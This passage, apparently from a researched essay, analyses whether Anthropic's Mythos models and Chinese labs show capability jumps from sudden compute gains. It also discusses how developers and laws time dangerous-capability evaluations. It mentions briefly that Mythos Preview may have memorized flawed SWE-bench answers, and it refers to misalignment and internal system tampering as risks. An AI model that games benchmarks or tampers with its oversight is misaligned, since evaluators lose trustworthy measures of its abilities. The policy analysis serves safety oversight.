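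The dates are plausible for a large training run. A Trainium2 is rated at about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole cluster could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. If Anthropic started in the fall, it could have finished pretraining during the winter and still had time for reinforcement learning. Its researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, when the company polled 130 of them for *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, but gave access only to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release.

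But the link between Mythos Preview and Rainier is an inference from timing, because neither company's account of these events connects the two. Amazon wrote that Anthropic would use the cluster for "future versions of Claude" without saying which ones. In explaining the jump, Anthropic mentioned advances in research but no particular cluster. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Nvidia, so it could have trained Mythos Preview partly or entirely elsewhere.

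### Five months or almost nine

The main evidence of a jump comes from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. The system card introduces the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same method but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic later fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, so the model arrived about five months ahead of that trend.

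Another calculation gives 8.6 months because it measures the change in slope. The system card splits the trend at a chosen model and compares the slopes before and after. With the split at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, which is 4.3 times as steep. Two months at 4.3 times the usual pace equals 8.6 months of progress.

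Ordinary progress would have accounted for two of those months, which leaves a lead of 6.6 months. The fitted slope also seems too steep. It implies a gain of more than 11 points in two months, but on Anthropic's chart Mythos Preview is only about 8 points above Opus 4.6. At 13.6 points a year, 8 points is seven months of progress. Subtracting the two months that had passed again gives a lead of five months.

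Reading much into a slope that depends on one new model is risky. If the split comes at Opus 4.5 instead, the late slope is only 1.86 times the early one. Anthropic also warns that Mythos Preview's score has large error bars, because most of the benchmarks used are too easy to measure its ability precisely.

#### Compared with everyone else's models

The AECI line covers only Anthropic's models. Those models had usually scored below OpenAI's on Epoch AI's public index, so a Claude model could be far above Anthropic's trend and still be close to the industry's.

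*How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, tests this by estimating the model's score on the public index. With the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, the estimate is 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry trend. Replacing one doubtful benchmark and adding a few others raises it to 161.5, or two months ahead. The uncertainty range for the first estimate runs from one month behind to almost four months ahead, so that one-month lead could easily be due to chance.

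Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, which put it ten months ahead of the trend. The benchmark is doubtful because OpenAI had found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the flawed ones and may have memorized some answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of problems, it was about three months ahead. It was about a month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and roughly on trend at operating a computer.

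The comparison may also overstate the model's lead, because the essay dates other models from when the public could use them but dates Mythos Preview from its announcement. Each month between the announcement and a general release would take a month off the lead. For Anthropic's own line, the effect could be the opposite, since the model existed for at least several weeks before the public heard of it.

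### Hacking skills

The case for a jump is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available by early May, is about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

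*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different result a month earlier. It pooled the cybersecurity tests then available and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the conflicting results. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received in April. Several of the tests were also close to saturated, and newer, harder ones showed a bigger gap. This makes the later estimate more convincing, though its interval is very wide.

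The advance was mainly in exploiting software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts at an earlier version of the task, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI assumes that models won't go straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and this result comes uncomfortably close to such a jump. The success was narrow, however, because almost every working attack used the same two bugs. In a version of the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview was still ahead but had to exploit others.

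Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so the improvement was less sudden than the rise in the rate of complete attacks, from zero to 30% in one release.

The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. The surge in reported vulnerabilities came after Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. When the model examined curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So some of the surge may have come from searching harder with skills that earlier models already had.

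### Why the model was better

Mythos Preview is probably much larger than any previous Claude model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that its tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6. Price is a poor guide to size, because it also depends on the profit margin and on how efficiently the model runs. But if Mythos Preview has five times as many weights and Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, it would have needed five times as much compute, which happens to be the multiple Amazon gave for Rainier. If Anthropic also used five times as much data, it would have needed 25 times as much compute.

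Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research has guessed from Anthropic's total compute supply that the training run used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly on the industry's trend for the largest runs, or a little below it if the trend is measured from GPT-4, since fivefold growth a year would have reached 3 × 10²⁷ by April 2026.

A run of that size might still have been above Anthropic's own trend. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. With fivefold yearly growth, that would rise to about 6.6 × 10²⁶ after eleven months, so a run of 10²⁷ would be about one and a half times the expected size. By the months-gained formula, the extra compute would add one to two months of progress.

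For compute alone to explain all five months, Anthropic would have needed three to five times the expected amount, or 2 to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Half a million Trainium2 chips would take six to ten months to do that much computation. This makes a purely hardware explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic could have started before Amazon finished the cluster or used other chips as well.

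#### What Anthropic credits

Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it gave external reviewers more information.

This explanation is compatible with a large role for hardware. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, so it compared the contributions of human researchers with those of AI assistance, not those of hardware. A method for training a much larger model would count as human research, but it would be of little use without a cluster big enough to try it on. The system card notes that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale.

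Mowshowitz combines the two causes in a similar way. He thinks Mythos Preview is about as good as one should expect from a larger model released a few months later, and that the real break was Anthropic learning how to make such a large model useful, which OpenAI had struggled to do with GPT-4.5. If other developers had also been keeping their models smaller than their hardware allowed, Anthropic's advance would have unlocked some capability that existing hardware could already support. But in that case developers had lacked a method, and more chips alone would not have been enough.

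AI assistance is the least likely cause of this jump. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but most of the work on it had depended on older models. The company also calculated that AI alone would double the pace of progress only if productivity rose about ten times as much as staff reported. Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that a fortyfold speedup in labor should do much more than double progress. But he also thinks the staff were exaggerating. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports Greenblatt's estimate that the true productivity gain was about 1.6-fold, which would speed up progress by less because research also needs compute.

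#### Catching up

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Anthropic had gone from consistently trailing OpenAI on the public index to being narrowly ahead, while the industry's trend had changed little. Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's conversion between the two indexes was meaningful. *How good is Mythos?* used its own method and reached a conclusion similar to Naam's, which makes his argument more credible.

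Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks Claude models should also be compared with other Claude models. Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses that made its predecessors score badly on the public index, so if it no longer trails, something has changed at Anthropic. That is a good reason to expect more from the company's next models. For the frontier as a whole, the comparison with OpenAI matters more, and by that standard the jump was at most one or two months of progress.

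### One step or a faster pace

Todd raises the possibility that Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large amount for this one model. It couldn't keep doing that, so it would have brought future progress forward, and its next models would improve slowly until the old trend caught up. Alternatively, the gain could have been a permanent step, or the beginning of faster progress. These possibilities imply different distances above Anthropic's old trend line, in AECI points:

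| Date in 2026 | Progress brought forward | One permanent step | Step, then twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| June | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| October | 0 | 5.8 | 12.6 |

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored 1.0 point above the old line, well within the usual variation. Nine days is too short to show whether progress had accelerated, though some readers took the score as a sign that it hadn't. The score is more useful as evidence about the cause of Mythos Preview's gain. If the secret advance had improved every model Anthropic trained, Opus 4.7 should also have been well above the line, unless its training was too far along to benefit. Its ordinary score suggests that the gain came with the larger model. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't surpass Mythos Preview either.

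Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. It solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities but thought the results fit a roughly on-trend advance. Mythos Preview was already far above Anthropic's earlier trend line, and Mythos 5 improved on it, so Anthropic hadn't fallen back to that line by June. The outcomes in all three columns of the table were still possible at that point, though the first would require Anthropic to make no further progress.

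The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, has additional safeguards against misuse. It scored about 162 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly on the industry's trend line in early June. Any lead Mythos Preview had over that trend in April was therefore gone by the time ordinary customers could use a model of that class.

In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was right on the trend that Anthropic's index had followed since Mythos Preview. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. Claude Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, followed in November. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Much of its evidence came from a task in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR had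 recorded its findings on September 23, about three weeks after it published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had most of the improvement well before the public release.

The release of several increasingly capable models in seven months is more consistent with faster progress than with a single jump. But each of these evaluations relied on a few tasks or on Anthropic's own data, and none measured how fast capabilities improved.

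#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's November 2026 assessment, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks and training compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

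If the old pace was 13.6 points a year, growth at 1.9 times that pace would put Anthropic about 12 points above its old trend line after a year. This is close to the last column of the table and about twice what the original jump can account for, so the central estimate favors a new slope. At the bottom of the interval, Anthropic would be about 7 points above the line, barely more than a permanent step would produce.

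METR offers two possible explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so some of the apparent acceleration is catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a shared scale understates its progress. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes any recent slope less reliable.

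The acceleration begins in the same month that Rainier became fully operational, but METR confidently rejected faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the timing is not strong evidence for the hardware explanation. Amazon's fivefold increase is consistent with METR's conclusion, because it may only have kept Anthropic's training compute on its usual trend.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress, so nobody outside the company can check how firmly the data rule out compute as a cause. The company also dropped a planned examination of how it divides compute between safety research and improving its models. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that division.

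The cause of Anthropic's faster progress seems to have changed during the year. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's claim that human research produced the gains in Mythos Preview. By October 2026 it attributed most of the speedup to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

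If that is right, the step in April and the steeper slope afterward had different causes. A bigger model probably produced much of the step, with some help from new hardware. The slope depends more on how much the models help researchers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the slope from getting steeper over the next year.

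## Chinese developers and changes in export controls

A government can change a country's access to chips in a day, whereas a chip plant takes years to build. The United States has tightened or loosened its export controls on China several times since October 2022, when it first blocked sales of Nvidia's best AI chips there. If sudden access to hardware makes capability jump, Chinese models should have gained sharply on American ones after the United States loosened controls. No such gain is visible, partly because some of those changes let in hardly any chips.

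### What each opening let in

Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it until the fall of 2023, when the US tightened its rules. Omdia estimates that Tencent alone got about 50,000 H100-class chips in 2023. But Chinese companies were buying during the worldwide shortage, so they had to compete with everyone else for supply.

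Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it suits inference better than training. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s in 2024, equal in arithmetic speed to about 150,000 H100s. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20, which stopped sales, but it reversed that decision in July.

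The reversal led to very few H20 sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. At around $12,000 per chip, that is roughly 4,000 H20s, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 600 H100s. By then Chinese regulators were also impeding sales. They had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

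The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, so access to it could have mattered much more. On January 15, 2026, the US stopped presuming it would deny export licenses for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include certifying that the US has enough supply, having the chips tested there, and guarding against remote use by unauthorized customers. In February, Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and didn't know whether China would allow the chips in. The rule change alone is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers got more compute.

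Chinese developers could also gain access to AI chips through data centers outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era licensing system for AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may then have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, said that companies with a Chinese parent had needed licenses all along. It is unclear how many chips these companies had acquired by then.

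Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. A rule of November 19, 2026 restricts this by requiring a license for chips that go into a data center supplying "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined compute of linked data centers, and that existing services have 90 days to get a license. That gives them until mid-February 2027.

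The threshold is roughly equal to 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the usual sustained speed, 750 H100s would need a little over four months for a training run of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what a leading Chinese model used in late 2024. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them about a century.

Individual rental deals were probably small by American standards. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, recently canceled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the October rent of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that money would have paid for about 2,200 chips for a year, with about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 1.

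### The gap before and after

Comparing Chinese models with the frontier's trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives these gaps:

| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | Frontier trend at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 142.6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | 149.7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 154.6 | 9 |
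| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 (preliminary) | 163.4 | 7 |

Each score could be off by two or three points, equivalent to about two or three months, so only the larger differences are meaningful. In Epoch AI's own comparison, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The gap was small in January 2025, over a year after the H800 ban. Chips bought before a ban keep working, so a ban takes time to affect developers. The gap grew in the second half of 2025, when the H20 was legal again but few Chinese companies were buying it.

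Chinese developers also made progress that year without much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months later, was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost six points higher.

Kimi K3 is the best candidate for a jump in capability after access to chips eased. It appeared after a year in which Chinese companies had easier access to chips abroad, and it has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end web development.

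On broader measures, Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's preliminary score of 155.5, which falls between the scores of two American models released four to five months earlier. The best Chinese score had risen by about 10 points in a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Kimi K3 may have made up some of the ground Chinese developers lost in late 2025, but they were no closer to the frontier than they had been the previous July.

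Other evaluators found gaps of a similar size. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute's estimates suggest that the gap narrowed modestly over more than a year.

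Bloomberg Intelligence's figures look more dramatic. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

But the gap between two models' percentage scores can shrink just because the tests are getting too easy. Suppose the models score 70% and 80% on a benchmark. If both improve by the same amount on the ECI's S-shaped curve, they might score 94% and 97%. The gap falls from ten points to three, even though neither model has gained on the other.

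#### Distillation

Chinese developers have also had access to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can save a great deal of compute. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. In October, researchers at DeepSeek reportedly estimated that losing distillation entirely could increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months.

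This makes the gap a poor measure of what chips alone contribute. If Chinese developers lose hardware but distill more, the gap may stay the same even though the hardware mattered. In late 2026 they faced tighter limits on both, so it will be hard to tell which limit caused any new delay.

### DeepSeek and the case for stored-up efficiency

A developer that can't get enough chips, such as DeepSeek, has good reason to find methods that need fewer of them. If it then gets many more chips, it can apply those methods at a larger scale and might overtake rivals that had used their chips less efficiently.

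DeepSeek's technical report on V3, released in December 2024, gives a training time of 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At $2 an hour that comes to $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

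Dividing by the training time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, slightly less than a typical H100 sustains, so DeepSeek's chips weren't running unusually fast. Much of the saving came from using only a small part of the model for each token. Using all 671 billion weights would have taken 18 times as much calculation.

xAI used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 3, which scored 138.7. An updated V3 from the following month scored 136.5. If DeepSeek had suddenly received a hundred times as much compute, and its methods had worked equally well at that scale, the months-gained formula would put its model about 14 months further along. (This assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year.) It would have scored about 153 in March 2025, which no American model did until November.

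That would have been a very large jump. But DeepSeek published its methods and the model's weights, and several American companies already had far more chips. If DeepSeek's methods were so much better and worked at any scale, one of those companies should have been able to produce the jump during 2025. xAI's Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as V3 and came out almost seven months later, yet it scored 147.4, slightly below the frontier's trend. The frontier kept rising at about its usual pace.

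The likely explanations are that American developers may already have had methods about as good as DeepSeek's, or that DeepSeek's methods may save less at larger scales. Possibly, rivals also couldn't fully use the methods without the DeepSeek team's experience. That would strengthen the argument for a jump, but probably not enough to account for a factor of a hundred.

Efficient methods also spread both to and from Chinese developers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them, while the rest came from elsewhere.

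Pilz and colleagues generalize the objection. As methods and hardware improve, a poorer developer can reach a given level of performance for less money, but a richer one can reach a higher level with the same money. If both have equal access to the improvements, the richer developer keeps its lead. Its lead shrinks only if performance approaches a ceiling or if the poorer developer can keep some of its methods secret, whereas DeepSeek published its methods.

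### Whether hardware limits slow better algorithms

Export controls might also lead to fewer good ideas, because researchers need chips to test them. Barnett examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how much compute the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

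Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various limits. Capping hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

I think that conclusion is too strong for frontier AI. The estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and often later tests at larger scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning, which has become much more important. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, although a few innovations that help mainly at large scale may account for most of the efficiency gains.

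Researchers also need more hardware over time. Among innovations that required significant compute, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If Barnett's trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, more than the roughly 750 that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without triggering the November rule. This wouldn't stop Chinese companies' research, because they also have chips at home, but foreign clusters would become less useful for it.

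Barnett also suggests that scarce compute would push researchers toward methods that take little compute to develop and that help smaller models. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, may be an example. Z.AI built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. If a developer under export controls mostly accumulates ideas like this, it will gain less from a huge cluster than the argument for a jump assumes.

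### If Moonshot loses its overseas chips

Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

How far this would set Moonshot back depends on how good the delayed models are. Its scores have been rising by about 14 ECI points a year, or seven per release. If each release still adds seven points but takes twice as long, Moonshot will fall another six months behind the frontier every year. If each new model is instead as close to the frontier at release as before, the typical gap will grow by about three months, because customers will be using older models on average.

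Reopening access should bring Moonshot's releases back to one every six months, which would look like a return to its earlier rate of progress. For capability to jump, Moonshot would also have to make up for the releases it missed.

Z.AI is late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights and was planned for release in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the compute rule could push the release into 2027. The rule was too new to have caused the original delay.

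### What lifting the controls would change

The United States hasn't fully lifted its controls since 2022, so the effect of lifting them has to be calculated. Suppose a Chinese developer's best model is six months behind the frontier, but its methods are as good as its rivals'. If training compute grows fivefold a year on the normal trend and algorithms improve tenfold, the developer would need about seven times its expected compute to catch up. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, it would need about four times.

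Catching up with the frontier would be a big change for China and for US policy, but it would not advance the frontier. The same developer would have to gain 11 months to put the frontier five months ahead of its trend, about the smallest jump the ECI can reliably show. That would take 12 to 36 times its expected compute, not counting any delays in getting the hardware to work. Distillation would not help much, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

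While chips are scarce, any that go to China are unavailable to other buyers. The reverse seems to have happened in November 2026, when data centers in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rent for a B300 fell by 7% in under a month, though other factors may have contributed. If lifting the controls reduced a leading American developer's training compute by 10%, the formula implies that its models would be only about ten days behind where they would otherwise have been. The same chips could help a Chinese developer much more, because it starts with fewer.

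So lifting the controls could narrow the gap by several months within a year or two while leaving the frontier close to its trend. The public frontier might still jump. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, partly because of legal uncertainty, when Kimi K3 came out. A close Chinese competitor would give them a reason to release such models sooner, and the public would suddenly see capability gains that had happened months earlier.

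## When to evaluate models if compute can rise abruptly

A developer that suddenly gets a much larger cluster could train a model far more capable than the last one it tested. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, so that they can choose safeguards before many people use them. The results go out of date as models improve, so every developer needs a rule for when to test again. The rule can require new tests on a set date, when effective compute has grown by a set multiple, when a model reaches a set score on a quick test that the developer repeats often, or at a step such as giving a model to staff or releasing it to the public.

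When compute grows steadily, these rules produce similar schedules. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from more training compute and threefold from better algorithms. If it tests every six months, each new model has about four times the effective compute of the last one tested. But if the developer gets ten times the training compute it expected, the next model has about 39 times the effective compute of the last one tested. That is 16 months of ordinary progress between tests instead of six.

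### What current rules use

Most current rules combine a regular schedule with triggers tied to increases in capability. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. For a model that only its staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

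Rules about staff use matter because a company's best model is often one the public can't use. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff were using the stronger one heavily. A rule that required tests only before release would not have covered either model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, describes a process for reviewing models before staff get them. One limitation it lists for its safety argument is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

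OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also ties reviews to steps in a model's rollout, requiring one before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Google DeepMind relies more on measured capability. Its 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which the company tries to set low enough to get an alert before any model reaches a dangerous level. How low they must be depends on how fast models improve between rounds of testing. A margin that covers six months of ordinary progress would be too small if a model made 16 months' worth of progress between tests.

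The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that this threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, and that regulators cannot independently check the compute that developers report. A run that uses 10²⁷ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days reaches the threshold after one day. Crossing it therefore shows that a large run has begun, but does not help a regulator decide when to test the model.

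The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act, is more flexible. Under the code, developers should fully assess a model before putting it on the market and, in most cases, update their reports on their most capable models every six months. They should also run lighter tests at points they define in advance, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or who has access.

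American state laws tie reporting mainly to a model's release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It also requires them to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for both laws and for the EU's act, so a weakness in how companies time their tests can carry over into law.

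Testing is voluntary at the federal level, at least on paper. President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

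### Why developers dropped compute multiples

The first company frameworks relied much more on compute. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and also every three months for fine-tuning. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a twofold increase takes about three months, a fourfold increase about six and a sixfold increase about eight.

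That first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to pause whenever its ability to scale up outpaced its safety procedures. To leave time to respond, the policy set a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute it would need to be dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm was due for another test at four times its effective compute, before it reached six times, where it could be dangerous.

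Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval from three months to six, because repeating tests so often had left its teams less time to make them thorough or to improve their methods.

The fourfold trigger stayed in place until February 2026, when a complete rewrite replaced it with the regular risk reports and extra analyses. Google DeepMind had dropped its own numerical triggers a year earlier. It promised instead to test its best models regularly, and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

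One part of Anthropic's current policy could miss a jump that comes from hardware. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold, and a doubled pace means 81-fold growth. But a doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it. If better hardware made compute grow 27-fold while efficiency grew threefold, effective compute would also grow 81-fold, but the model wouldn't cross the threshold this way.

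That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect AI improving itself. A developer would need another trigger to respond to a sudden delivery of chips.

### A 100-day run on a new cluster

The old fourfold rule shows how much a sudden increase in compute shortens the time available for testing. Suppose a new cluster lets a developer train a model at a steady rate for 100 days, ending with 20 times the effective compute of the last model it tested. Each round of tests takes 30 days, roughly the month that version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave as its ideal, and training continues during the tests.

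| Day | Effective compute, compared with the last tested model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1× | The new model draws level with the old one |
| 20 | 4× | The first round of tests begins |
| 30 | 6× | The run passes the end of a sixfold buffer |
| 50 | 10× | The first results arrive |
| 80 | 16× | The second round begins |
| 100 | 20× | Training ends |
| 110 | 20× | The second results arrive |

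On the ordinary trend, effective compute takes about 55 days to rise from four times to six times the last tested level, so a month of testing can finish before the buffer runs out. In this run, the same rise takes ten days. By the time the developer learns what the day-20 model could do, the current model has two and a half times as much effective compute.

A six-month rule might require no tests during the run, and a rule tied to staff use would let the developer wait until training ended. The developer could also pause the run during each round of tests, but training would then take 160 days instead of 100.

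A less disruptive approach is to run quick automated tests without stopping training, and pause only if a result comes close to a dangerous level. Under a similar provision in Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model fell just short of a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until it had stronger safeguards.

It also makes sense to schedule more of the tests early in the run. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the new model makes half of its gain over the old one between day 5 and day 22, and the other half over the next 78 days.

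### Why it's hard to tell when a test is due

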